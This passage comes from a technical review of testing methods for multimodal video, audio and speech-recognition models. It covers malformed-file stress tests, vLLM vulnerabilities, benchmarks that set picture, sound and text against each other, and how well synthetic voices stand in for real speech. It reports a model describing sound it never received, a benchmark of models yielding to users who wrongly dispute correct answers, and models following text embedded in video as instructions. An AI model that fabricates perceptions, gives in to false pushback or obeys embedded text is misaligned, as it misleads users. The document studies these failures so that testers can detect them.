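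NVIDIA's video generator can also produce video in which every pixel is random. This video compresses badly, so the file is large for its length and gives the decoder much more data to process than static slides do. The two kinds of video therefore test different limits, and a service that handles one well may struggle with the other.

### Testing the file handling

The table lists five ways to alter a file.

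| Change | Component under stress | What to measure | Protective limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many scene cuts | Scene detector and language model | Scenes found, prompt length, memory, time, missing content | Maximum number of scenes and prompt length |
| Extreme dimensions | Decoder and image resizing | Peak memory, legibility after resizing | Maximum pixels and aspect ratio, checked before decoding |
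| Very high frame rate | Decoder and frame sampler | Decoding time, frames kept, changed answers | Maximum frames decoded and kept |
| Inconsistent timestamps | File reader and frame sampler | Errors, frames sampled, reported event times | Timestamp checks and a time limit |
| Damaged bytes | File reader and decoder | Crashes, hangs, error messages, changed answers | A separate decoding process with memory and time limits |

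Developers should run these tests on their own system, on an isolated machine with no customer data and with fixed limits on memory, disk space and time. A few small clips show the trend in memory use clearly enough to set a limit, so developers don't need to push the system until it breaks. For example, if doubling the number of scenes from 50 to 100 doubles the memory used, growth is roughly linear. If memory use quadruples, the software may be comparing every scene with every other one.

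Answers can get worse long before the system runs out of memory. To measure this with scene cuts, the tester can vary the number of scenes in a video of fixed length, put a different word in each scene and count how many words appear in the answer. The system is more likely to miss short scenes when it samples frames, so the tester should first confirm that it samples every scene. Otherwise, a word could be missing because the system sampled no frame from that scene, rather than because there were too many scenes.

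Dimensions cause a similar problem. Alibaba Cloud's sample code rejects a video if one side is more than 200 times as long as the other. Below that limit, a very wide video can pass the check and still become illegible when a service shrinks it or changes its shape. The service still returns a fluent answer, so a test that checks only for crashes would pass.

AWS says that a 60-frame-per-second video should perform as well as a 30-frame-per-second one, which testers can use as a metamorphic relation for frame rate. A system that keeps every tenth frame would keep twice as many from the 60-frame version, which would raise its memory use and might change its answer. If the system samples by time instead, only the decoding work should increase much.

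Some software uses timestamps or the stated frame rate to decide which frames to take. Alibaba Cloud's sample code divides the number of frames by the frame rate to get the duration. The gate clip has 360 frames, so at the correct 30 frames per second it lasts 12 seconds and provides 24 frames at the default sampling rate. If the file wrongly stated 10 frames per second, the code would calculate 36 seconds and 72 frames. A system that relied on that frame rate might report the gate sign at 9 to 15 seconds instead of 3 to 5.

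Double's script for altering timestamps can change a video file's creation and modification dates, as well as its table of frame durations. The two kinds of change need different oracles. A new creation date shouldn't affect a description of the video, so any consistent change in the answer is suspicious. A new frame duration may change the correct answer, so the tester has to work out what the altered file should show.

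Even if the software reads the timestamps correctly, models may use them differently. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes a test that reversed the frames but kept each frame's original position number. In one example, the background originally changed from pink to blue, so the reversed frames went from blue to pink. Molmo2 followed the position numbers and answered "pink to blue", while Qwen3-VL followed the order of the pictures. The two models had similar scores on an ordinary test of temporal understanding. The researchers changed numbers inside the model, not timestamps in a file, but the result suggests that files with conflicting timing could affect the two models differently.

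Damaged bytes can affect frames long after the damage, because later frames depend on earlier ones. If a file has a key frame every 250 frames, one error can spoil up to 8.3 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Damage before the gate sign appears could therefore make the sign illegible. The tester should decode the damaged file with separate software and look at the result before blaming the model. The system may respond to a ruined file with a clear error message, but it should not confidently describe scrambled blocks.

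### Documented flaws in AI serving software

Double lists crashes, endless loops and exhausted memory among the possible effects of such files, but reports no measured failures in any particular system. Public records of software flaws show that some of these risks are real. The examples below illustrate two kinds of fault in vLLM, open-source software for running language models.

*CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes two flaws that together could let an attacker run code on a vLLM server. vLLM's error message for an invalid image could reveal a memory address, and the decoder for JPEG 2000 images could write beyond the memory set aside for it. The problem affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until a fix in 0.14.1.

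The decoder fault came from media software that vLLM relies on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies it as a separate, earlier flaw and rates the combination as critical for several of the company's AI products. Developers who test only their own code would miss a fault like this. They also need to record the version of every decoder they use and test the complete service, including what its error messages reveal.

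According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755*, the other fault meant that a request could bypass vLLM's maximum number of frames by supplying a video as separate JPEG images. The server would decode all of them into memory and could crash. OSV's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity as 6.5 out of 10 and lists the affected versions as 0.7.0 until a fix in 0.19.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-5497* describes what seems to be the same fault but lists the affected versions as 0.8.0 and later.

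Since the records disagree about which versions are affected, testing the installed version is safer. This doesn't require a huge file. If the limit is 32 frames, the tester can send 33 small frames through each route the service accepts, such as an uploaded file, a web link and a list of images. Every route should reject the request or reduce it to 32 frames.

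## What happens when picture, sound and text disagree?

A system can decode a video correctly, sample the right frames and still ignore the soundtrack. Ordinary videos rarely reveal this because their pictures and sound carry much of the same information. If a clip shows a dog barking, a model can name the sound from the picture alone.

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, measured how often such guessing succeeds. They replaced the soundtracks of short videos with silence and asked models to choose the sound from a list. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, now long out of date, still picked the original sound for 59.2% of the clips. If the soundtracks had been left in, those answers would have looked like evidence that the model used the audio.

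A tester can find out which channel a model relies on by making the channels disagree. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, MMA-Bench, has 658 videos in which a visible object makes the sound, plus a copy of each with the wrong soundtrack, such as a video of a church bell with the sound of a dog barking. Every clip has one question about the picture and one about the sound, so each question has a single right answer even when the channels conflict. On the mismatched clips, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and an older open model, PandaGPT, identified the picture about as well as on the originals, but identified the sound only 1% to 4% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 got worse at both questions, so in those models each channel interfered with the other.

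### Shifting, muting and swapping the sound

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, tested newer models by editing the sound of real videos and leaving the picture alone. They used clips of accidents, such as falls and skiing crashes, because these have a clear moment of impact and viewers expect a particular sound. They made three kinds of edit:

- Shift moves the soundtrack about two seconds earlier or later. The model has to decide whether sound and picture are synchronised and, if not, which comes first.
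- Mute replaces the soundtrack with silence. The prompt is "Describe the audio you hear in this video."
- Swap substitutes the soundtrack of another video. The model has to describe what it sees and hears.

The unedited videos serve as controls, and GPT-5.4 sorts the models' free-form answers into categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each edit.

| Model | Timing: original → shifted | Presence of sound: original → muted | Matching sound: original → swapped |
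|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.9 → 46.5 | 100.0 → 13.4 | 93.6 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 → 1.4 | 95.1 → 0.0 | 75.4 → 37.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 83.8 → 13.7 | 100.0 → 19.0 | 95.8 → 4.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 → 9.9 | 99.3 → 2.1 | 89.4 → 15.3 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2 → 20.1 | 95.7 → 54.9 | 90.1 → 15.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 35.9 → 26.8 | 66.2 → 4.2 | 88.7 → 19.9 |

Qwen3-Omni probably never compared the timing, which would explain why its score fell from 100% on the original clips to 1.4% on the shifted ones. It answered "synchronised" for every original clip and for 98% of the shifted ones. A program that always gave this answer would score 100% and 0%. The full timing test includes each video in three versions (original, early and late), so the same program would score 33.3%, close to Qwen3-Omni's 34.3%.

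Gemini-3.1-Pro got 46.5% of the shifted clips right and gave the wrong direction for roughly another 20%, so it reported a mismatch in about two-thirds of them. However, it also reported a mismatch in 45% of the original clips. Nemotron-3-Omni reported mismatches in 64% of the original clips and a little under half of the shifted ones, so its correct answers on shifted clips may be little more than guesses.

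Sampling one frame per second shouldn't have hidden an offset this large, although slow sampling does make much smaller offsets harder to detect. In another test with offsets of different sizes, Gemini did better on larger ones, as one would expect from a model that compares sound and picture. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o-4.5 did badly at every size.

Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 through an interface that passed on only the video frames. When asked about a clip whose sound was delayed by 2.39 seconds, GPT-5.5 answered that the impact sound lined up with the man's fall and estimated any offset at under 0.2 seconds, although it had received no sound. A tester who used only synchronised videos would have marked the same answer correct.

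The mute and swap results are harder to interpret, partly because the prompts ask a model to describe the audio it hears, which implies that there is some. The judge's rules also count an ambiguous answer as a failure. Ming-Omni-2.0 still recognised that more than half of the silent clips had no sound, so the task is possible with this prompt. But the same models might do better if a user asked a neutral question, such as "Does this video have sound?"

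In the swap test, a model could accurately describe a skier in the picture and a cooking lesson in the soundtrack, yet fail because it didn't mention that the two don't match. The score therefore mixes two abilities, recognising the sound and pointing out the mismatch unprompted.

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing each description with what was on the soundtrack. Qwen2.5-Omni, an older model, scored 60% for its descriptions of sound on ordinary videos and 23% on videos with swapped soundtracks. The picture therefore affected what the model reported hearing, not only whether it commented on the mismatch.

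They then converted the model's internal activations for the sound into words and found terms such as "keyboard" and "horse" that matched the real soundtrack. These words scored 61.4% for covering the actual sounds, even on clips where the final description left them out. When they stopped the later layers from using the picture, the descriptions of swapped sound improved. This suggests that the model had encoded the sound but that the picture overrode it. The 61.4% and 23% aren't fully comparable, though, because a loose list of words is easier to get right than a description.

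### What targeted training improved

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to check the sound. They first fine-tuned it on examples made from edited videos, then trained it on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. In one pair, the better answer pointed out that the fall came at about 5.0 seconds and the impact sound at 3.1, while the worse one called them synchronised. The pairs also included material about ordinary videos, to preserve the model's other abilities.

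Accuracy on the timing test rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. On a separate timing test made from other videos, it rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, so part of the improvement carried over. The average over six benchmarks rose by 12 points, but the two timing tests account for about 95% of that gain. The other four scores changed by −0.3 to +3.0 points.

Training only on timing edits hardly helped with muted or swapped sound. After the researchers added some examples with muted and swapped sound, the average over all three tests was 28 points higher than the original model's. A tester therefore can't substitute one of these edits for the others.

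### Does the answer follow the timing?

A model can also fail to connect a sound with what is on screen at that moment. In *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026) added a cue sound to clips showing four actions and asked which action was visible during the cue. They then moved the soundtrack by 4, 8 or 16 seconds so that the cue overlapped a different action. OmniVinci, the model they tested, repeated its old answer in 34.3% to 38.0% of cases and gave the new correct answer in only 22.7% to 29.4%. Random guessing among the four actions and "none of the above" would be correct 20% of the time.

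Models may have often given the old answer because the researchers moved the whole soundtrack, so the sounds of the original action moved with the cue. If the cue originally coincided with someone pouring water, it still coincides with the sound of pouring. A model that identified the action from the sound would give the old answer, which is wrong because the question asks what is visible. Moving only the cue would test this explanation.

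Jeong and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. It compares the model's output on the normal input with its output on shifted inputs, and favours answers that depend on the correct alignment. This raised OmniVinci's accuracy on the unshifted task from 44.3% to 49.8%. They tuned the strength of the adjustment on the same benchmarks they used to report results, so the true gain may be smaller.

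Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SyncRA*, used a stricter test with spoken phrases. In one video, a narrator says "heart failure" while a model of a heart is on screen, and the question asks what is visible during that phrase. Xu and colleagues made four versions of each video:

| Version | Does the correct scene change? |
|---|---|
| Original | – |
| Sections of the sound exchanged | Yes |
| Sections of the picture exchanged | Yes |
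| Both exchanged in the same way | No |

The last version is a control. It moves everything to a new time but keeps each phrase with its original scene, so a model that fails here may just handle edited video poorly. A model that always gives the original answer is right on only the first and last of the four versions.

Qwen3-Omni answered all four versions correctly for 13.25% of the phrases. This rose to 34.00% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions about videos, and to 62.50% when training also rewarded similar internal representations for sounds and pictures from the same moment. Before any fine-tuning, Nemotron got all four right for only 0.5% of the phrases, about as often as random guessing would. Yet it answered 72.6% of the questions correctly on Daily-Omni, an ordinary benchmark that supplied most of the videos for this test. A good score on ordinary video questions is therefore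 weak evidence that a model pairs sounds with the right pictures.

### One subject in eight conditions

The tests so far set picture against sound. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) adds written text. OMD-Bench, as it is called for short, has 27 subjects that people can recognise equally well from a video, a sound or a written passage. Each of its 255 questions is tested with every combination of original and altered channels, which gives 2³ = 8 conditions. Each condition has one version with real media and one with generated media, for a total of 4,080 test cases.

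Suppose the subject is a dog and the question is "Which film is about this?" The options are *101 Dalmatians*, *Black Beauty*, *The Aristocats*, *Jurassic Park* and "cannot tell". If the tester alters the picture, it shows a piano. Altered sound is rain, and altered text describes a train. The last column shows the average accuracy of ten models in each condition, over all subjects, on the benchmark's generated media.

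| Picture | Sound | Text | Expected answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | Dog | *101 Dalmatians* | 90.0% |
| Piano | Dog | Dog | *101 Dalmatians* | 83.9% |
| Dog | Rain | Dog | *101 Dalmatians* | 89.3% |
| Dog | Dog | Train | *101 Dalmatians* | 70.5% |
| Piano | Rain | Dog | *101 Dalmatians* | 79.6% |
| Piano | Dog | Train | *101 Dalmatians* | 36.4% |
| Dog | Rain | Train | *101 Dalmatians* | 68.7% |
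| Piano | Rain | Train | Cannot tell | 52.6% |

Altering only the text lowered the score by 19.5 points, altering only the picture lowered it by 6.1, and altering only the sound lowered it by 0.7. In one case, the picture and sound were both of a car, and Gemini 2.5 had to name the country that developed it. It ignored both and answered "Italy" because the altered text was about medieval bell foundries.

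People identified the subjects from each channel alone about 93% to 95% of the time, so the sounds weren't noticeably harder to recognise. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the written passages may still contain richer clues than the other channels, which would make text look more influential than it is. The models are also old now, and one, GPT-4o-mini, received a written description instead of the sound.

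Altering two channels causes a more serious problem. If the picture shows a piano, the text describes a train and only the sound is a dog's, nothing in the clip makes the dog the right subject. The answer options can show that the dog is intended, because *101 Dalmatians* is listed and no film about pianos or trains is. When the researchers removed the options and tested two versions of Qwen3-Omni, accuracy fell from about 66% with no altered channels to about 6% with two. Much of this drop may have occurred because the question no longer had a clear answer.

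The same problem affects the results on abstention, which here means choosing "cannot tell". With two channels altered, Gemini 2.0 abstained 43.8% of the time, while under 2% of the human reference answers were "cannot tell". Abstaining is a reasonable response to three channels that show three different things, but Al Nazi and colleagues count the model's high rate as excessive caution.

When all three channels were altered, the reference answer was "cannot tell" in about 98% of cases. Gemini 2.0 abstained in 81.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 in 59.6% and VideoLLaMA2 in 14.9%. Gemini 2.5's average confidence in its chosen answer was still 96.9%, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of its errors. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered their average accuracy in this condition from 52.6% to 45.8%.

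### Why text wins some tests and pictures win others

OMD-Bench finds that models depend most on text, while other studies find that they depend most on the picture. The tests by Wen, Jeong and Selvakumar and their colleagues include no written passage that conflicts with the picture or sound, so they can show only that models tend to rely on pictures more than sound, which OMD-Bench also finds.

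In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also included text and found that models still usually followed the picture. They built 2,000 conflicts in which a still image, a sound and a sentence each point to a different answer, such as a dog, a cat and a horse. The questions are open-ended and avoid words like "see" and "hear". In 18 of 20 combinations of model and type of evidence, models most often followed the image alone. In 18 of the 20, they followed the sound alone less often than the image alone or the text alone.

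Differences in design could explain why text had the most influence in one benchmark and images in the other. OMD-Bench uses narrative passages and multiple-choice questions, whereas *Tri-PvP* uses single sentences and no answer options. OMD-Bench also measures how much accuracy falls when one channel contradicts two others that agree, while *Tri-PvP* measures which channel a model's answer follows when all three disagree. Even within OMD-Bench, the influence of text depends on whether the model is given answer options. When text was the only unaltered channel, the average score was 79.6% with options, but the two Qwen models scored only 0.8% to 4.3% without them.

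Piao and colleagues also separate direct evidence from claims. A photograph of a dog is direct evidence, while a picture of the words "a dog is involved here" is a claim. Similarly, barking is direct evidence and a synthetic voice that mentions a dog is a claim. Each conflict appears in all four combinations of these picture and sound types, making 8,000 test cases.

This distinction had large effects. When the sound was a spoken claim, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image alone in 49.7% of cases when the image was a photograph, but only 12.7% when it was written words. Most models showed the opposite pattern for sound, following speech more often than recordings. With photographs as the images, Gemma 4 followed the sound alone in 0.9% of cases for recordings and 25.4% for speech. This may be because developers often train image encoders on photographs and audio encoders on speech recognition.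 The gate clip contains only claims (a written sign and a spoken announcement), so results from tests with barking dogs may not predict how a model will handle it.

The order of the inputs also mattered. When the image and sound were both claims, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of cases if it came first and 17.4% if it came in the middle. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 12.2% if it came first and 44.0% if it came last. A tester who can control the order should vary it, because testing only one order could make either model seem to have a fixed preference.

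Chen and colleagues also put a false caption, such as "Vehicle", in the prompt before the question, and all four models they tested became much less accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and PandaGPT lost more accuracy from the false caption than from a mismatched soundtrack.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that models rely most on text or most on pictures. The most consistent finding is that non-speech sound has little influence. A tester could measure the effect of text length by pairing the same images and sounds with a one-word label, a sentence and a full paragraph.

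### When something in the clip settles the conflict

In *Tri-PvP*, no channel is more trustworthy than another, but a careful viewer can resolve the contradictions in *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026). Its roughly 3,400 questions are built from 25 templates. Some templates contain a contradiction, and others spread the answer over several channels. People answered 88.64% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.17% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 43.98% for Qwen3-Omni. Gemini-3.1-Pro may have had an advantage because a related model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the questions.

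Ten models scored very differently on two of the contradictory templates. They averaged 61.6% when the clip contained an explicit disclaimer, for instance that a ruler in the picture was only illustrative, but 5.5% when the video showed what caused an event while a voice confidently blamed something else. The disclaimer probably helped, but the clips that had one also included a separate still image that could settle the disagreement. Removing the disclaimer and the image one at a time would show which mattered more.

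Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% to 95% of failures came from relying on only one channel. The rest came mostly from combining the channels incompletely. A third channel often helped. For example, Qwen3-Omni answered 36.7% of the conflicts correctly when they involved only video and sound, and 77.8% when there was also a still image. The two groups of conflicts use different templates, however, so the image may not be the only reason for the difference.

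### What should the system answer?

The right response to a conflict depends on the question. If a sign and a voice give different gate numbers, "What number does the voice give?" still has one correct answer, but "Which gate should I go to?" may not.

A tester can use both kinds of question with the gate clip. Suppose the sign shows 14, the voice gives 37 and the subtitles say 52:

| Question | Correct answer | What an error might mean |
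|---|---|---|
| What number is on the sign? | 14 | 37 or 52 suggests that speech or subtitles replaced the sign |
| What number does the voice give? | 37 | 52 suggests that the system used the subtitles instead |
| What number do the subtitles give? | 52 | 37 suggests that the system used the speech instead |
| Which gate is it? | The sources disagree | A single number shows which channel won |

Three numbers can be assigned to the three channels in six ways, and the tester should use all six in case the model tends to output one of the numbers whichever channel it is in. The controls are one clip with the same number in all three channels and three clips with a number in only one channel, a different one each time.

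For the last question, Piao and colleagues treat pointing out the conflict as the right response, but also accept an answer that reports all three channels without choosing between them. This makes sense when nothing favours one source. The models they tested rarely responded this way, except when both image and sound were claims. Even then, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni to 60.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

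Sometimes the clip gives a reason to trust one source over the others. If the sign shows 14 and a later announcement says "the gate has changed to thirty-seven", the correct answer is 37, and a system that only reports the disagreement is less helpful than it should be. The tester therefore has to write down, before the test, which source the system should follow and why.

Not every mismatch is an error. Films have background music, documentaries have narrators, and a translated interview may use a different voice from that of the person on screen. A model trained to report every difference between sound and picture would give many useless warnings about such videos, so the test set should include some of them as controls.

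Text inside a video can contradict the other channels, and a model may also follow it as an instruction, as some speech recognisers do with spoken commands.

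## How well do results on synthetic speech predict results on recordings?

A synthetic voice can mislead a tester in two ways. A false alarm is a failure on the synthetic clip that disappears when a person says the same words. A missed failure occurs when the recogniser handles the synthetic clip correctly but gets the person's words wrong. To count either kind, a tester has to run the same recogniser on synthetic and human versions of the same sentences.

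### Counting false alarms

Lau and colleagues did this in 2023 with 21,925 sentences from two collections of people reading books aloud. Four TTS programs spoke every sentence, which gave 87,700 synthetic clips for each of five recognisers. A clip counted as a false alarm if it met three conditions:

- The recogniser under test transcribed the human recording correctly.
- It transcribed the synthetic version incorrectly.
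- At least one other recogniser also got the synthetic version wrong.

The third condition is meant to make it more likely that the audio is at fault, and it lowers the count compared with using only the first two. The table shows false alarms as a share of all synthetic clips, calculated from the published counts.

| Recogniser | LJ Speech (one reader) | LibriSpeech | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepspeech | 11.0% | 28.8% | 20.79% |
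| Deepspeech2 | 21.0% | 41.6% | 32.25% |
| Vosk | 21.0% | 5.8% | 12.71% |
| Wav2letter++ | 18.6% | 31.8% | 25.82% |
| Wav2vec2 | 22.9% | 43.4% | 34.16% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 21% to 34% for all five recognisers, but Vosk's figure is 12.71%. Vosk's figure is low because it transcribed the human recordings in LibriSpeech so badly that few clips could meet the first condition, and Lau and colleagues set those results aside. Wav2vec2's figure may be raised by the opposite effect, since a recogniser that does well on human speech has more chances to produce a false alarm.

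The paper also describes these percentages as shares of failed tests, but they match the counts only as shares of all tests. A developer deciding whether to investigate a failure needs the share of failed tests, which must be higher. For example, if Wav2vec2 had failed on half of its synthetic clips, 34% of all clips would be 68% of the failures.

The choice of voice made a large difference to the rate of false alarms. Google's TTS caused them in 17% of tests, GlowTTS in 24%, Festival in 28% and Espeak in 32%. The voice in the gate clip comes from Espeak's successor. Five of the researchers rated ten clips from each program for quality and gave Google and GlowTTS the same score, 4.6 out of 5, so one voice can sound as good as another and still cause more false alarms.

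The team examined 500 false alarms and often found weak consonants and word endings, which turned "officers" into "offices" and "asked" into "ask". They also trained a classifier to predict from the text alone which sentences would cause false alarms in most combinations of voice and recogniser. It identified 96.4% of those sentences, and 98.3% of the sentences it flagged were correct. But they trained it on voices and recognisers that are now old, so a tester would have to retrain it for current ones.

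### Four kinds of agreement

Newer TTS programs can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) tested how much cloning helps, using 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers record on their own devices. They made several synthetic copies of each recording, adding one feature of the original at a time. They then ran six recognisers on the recordings and copies, and later repeated the analysis with 19.

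A synthetic test set can be good enough for one purpose but not another, so the team measured four kinds of agreement between results on synthetic speech and results on recordings. They set the pass marks before computing any results.

| Question | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ranking of the recognisers the same? | Kendall's τ, plus the order of pairs that differ significantly | τ of at least .80, and at least 90% of those pairs in the right order |
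| Are the error rates the same? | Difference in WER | At most 2 points for 80% of the recognisers |
| Are the same sentences hard? | Rank correlation ρ of the WER of each sentence, plus false alarms | ρ of at least .60, and at most 20% false alarms |
| Can a formula convert one WER to the other? | Average error of a straight-line prediction for a recogniser left out of the fit | At most 3 points |

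Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a τ of .80 means that 90% of pairs agree. The false-alarm rate here is the share of all combinations of recogniser and sentence in which only the synthetic version causes an error, without requiring confirmation from a second recogniser.

### What a synthetic test set is worth

Tuncer and colleagues also express the quality of a synthetic test set as a number of real recordings. Let W be a recogniser's WER on all the real recordings, W(S) its WER on the synthetic set, and Ŵ(n) its WER on n real recordings drawn at random. The set's worth is the n for which

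E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

averaged over the recognisers. Here E means the average over many random draws.

Suppose the true word error rate (WER) is 20% and the synthetic set gives 14%. If random samples of nine real recordings are also off by six points on average, the synthetic set estimates WER only as accurately as nine recordings, even if it contains thousands of clips. The error of a random sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a synthetic set that was off by three points would match about 36 recordings.

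The table shows results for two voice-cloning programs, XTTS-v2 and Chatterbox, with six recognisers. The gap is the average absolute difference in WER. "Channel" means the original recording's frequency balance, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression.

| Synthetic copy | XTTS: ρ | Gap, points | Worth | Chatterbox: ρ | Gap, points | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | .38 | 5.8 | 9 | .41 | 2.7 | 56 |
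| Stock voice of similar pitch | .38 | 7.9 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Stock voice + channel | .35 | 1.9 | 45 | .35 | 5.1 | 26 |
| Clone of the speaker | .44 | 3.6 | 32 | .55 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Clone + channel | .44 | 5.2 | 19 | .50 | 1.4 | 122 |
| Clone + channel + speaking rate | .41 | 13.5 | 3 | – | – | – |

The stock XTTS voice was worth only 9 recordings because it was too easy to recognise, with a WER 5.7 points lower than the volunteers' recordings. Adding the channel made it harder and raised its worth to 45. Chatterbox's stock voice was already close to the recordings in difficulty, so adding the channel made it too hard and halved its worth. The Chatterbox clone was slightly too easy without the channel. With the channel it was the best copy, and its WER was only 1.4 points from the real one.

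Matching the speaking rate made the XTTS clone far too hard. Tuncer and colleagues didn't measure whether people could still understand it, so the problem may be XTTS's speed control rather than rate matching itself.

The figures 9 and 122 come from different programs, so the fourteenfold difference between them doesn't measure the gain from cloning and channel matching. Within Chatterbox, the figure rose from 56 to 122, and with 19 recognisers it rose only from 66 to 70. The 95% interval around 122 runs from 49 to 239. The 122 is also likely to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy estimates.

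Stronger evidence comes from repeating the test on 507 recordings from VoxForge, another Turkish collection. VoxForge's recording sessions identify the speaker, whereas in Common Voice the team had to infer who was speaking from how similar the voices sounded. On VoxForge, Chatterbox's stock voice was worth 8 recordings (interval 3 to 18), and the clone with the channel was worth 54 (26 to 95).

Even the 507 real recordings from Common Voice were worth 251 on this scale, because their average WER differed slightly from that of the full set of 743 recordings. The team had chosen the 507 for having a second recording by what seemed to be the same speaker.

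### Hard sentences at the wrong level

The third cloning program, VoxCPM2, made the clones that most resembled the speakers. They also had the highest rank correlation with the real recordings, .62. But these clones were only as useful as three real recordings, because their average WER was 10.2 points too low.

These results don't conflict, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the error rates, not their size. Suppose three sentences have WERs of 10%, 20% and 40% when a volunteer reads them, and 2%, 5% and 12% when the clone does. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the average is about 23% for the volunteer and 6% for the clone. A tester could use the clone to find the hardest sentences but not to estimate how often the recogniser fails on human speech.

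The gap probably arises partly because a clone can copy a speaker's pronunciation habits without reproducing the cheap microphone and the noisy room. Adding these channel effects narrowed the VoxCPM2 gap from 10.2 to 6.9 points, so they explain only about a third of it. The rest may come from small irregularities in how people read a particular sentence. Clear misreadings occurred in only 5 of the 507 recordings.

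Generic noise is a poor substitute for a good voice clone. When the team added noise or echo from standard collections to the output of Piper, another program whose voice was too easy, Piper's worth rose from 4 to between 31 and 39. But its rank correlation fell from .48 to about .40, because the noise corrected the average difficulty by making the wrong sentences harder.

Some of the disagreement between the synthetic copies and the real recordings comes from chance variation in the TTS program, so no copy could have reached a correlation of 1. When the researchers generated the same XTTS clones twice with different random seeds, the two versions had a correlation of only .69 with each other. These clones used the target recording itself as the voice sample, and their correlation with the real recordings was .51.

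Synthetic speech predicted rankings much better than error rates. The six recognisers ranked in the same order on all the Chatterbox copies of the Common Voice recordings as on the real recordings. With 19 recognisers and all three programs, the rank correlation (τ) ranged from .78 to .95. False alarms with XTTS stayed between 23% and 29% at every step, above the 20% limit. Cloned voices are good enough to choose between a strong recogniser and a weak one, but each failure still needs checking against a person's voice.

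### Children's stories and spoken sums

The size and even the direction of the gap between results on synthetic speech and results on recordings depend on what people say and how a test scores it. The largest gaps here involve children.

Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, cloned the voices of children aged 7 to 12 who had told stories from pictures. They used the clones mainly to train Whisper-small, but also tested the model on clones of other children. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, made a cleaner comparison, in which the synthetic and real child speech contained the same words. *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results* (2022) used 120 synthetic and 120 real clips, and a recogniser trained on adult speech.

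A test of spoken arithmetic gave a very different result. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) built SYAUDIO, a benchmark that measures whether audio language models give in when a user wrongly disputes their answers. Some of its questions use a synthetic voice, so the team had three people record 100 of the maths problems and compared the scores on the recordings with those on the synthetic versions.

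| Test | Measure | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, Whisper-small as released | WER | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| Children's stories, Whisper-small trained on clones | WER | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Children, same words, Whisper large-v3 | WER | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Children, 2022 voices | WER | 25.6% | 15.3% |
| Maths problems, GPT-4o-Mini-Audio | Correct answers | 95% | 95% to 97% |
| Maths problems, Qwen2-Audio | Correct answers | 47% | 47% to 51% |

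The gap between 2.1% and 16.4% is larger than an ordinary test would show, because that recogniser was trained on the same kind of synthetic speech. Without that training, the WER on real speech was about two and a half times the WER on synthetic speech, instead of nearly eight times. Goodarzi and colleagues had also removed words such as "um" from the scripts so that the clones wouldn't say them, which probably made the synthetic speech even easier to recognise.

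Tay and colleagues report that real children caused almost six times as many errors as synthetic child voices speaking the same words, so different scripts can't explain the gap. They found that the synthetic voices imitated general qualities such as a child's pitch, but not the hesitations and unsteady articulation. In 2022, by contrast, synthetic children's voices were harder to recognise than real ones. A tester therefore can't apply a fixed correction, such as adding ten points to every synthetic result.

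Several differences between the tasks could explain why the maths scores agreed so well. The speakers were reading prepared questions aloud, which is what TTS programs do best. The models had to pick one of four answers, so they could miss a few words and still be right as long as they heard the numbers, whereas WER counts every lost word. For Qwen2-Audio, the arithmetic was probably harder than the listening, and a change of voice doesn't affect the arithmetic. Having adults read the children's stories aloud would help show how much of the gap comes from the speakers and how much from the scoring.

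The agreement on maths is also imprecise, because a score of 47 out of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest effect of the voice. Yao and colleagues present it as a check for obvious problems and call for tests with more accents, microphones and rooms.

Test results can differ greatly between read speech and conversation, even when every speaker is human. Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of artificial noise between stretches of speech in real English recordings. This raised the WER, averaged over seven recognisers, by 2.5 points for read sentences and 67.7 points for conversations. Most TTS voices sound like someone reading, so a synthetic version of this test would probably give a result closer to the one for read sentences.

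### Correcting many synthetic clips with a few recordings

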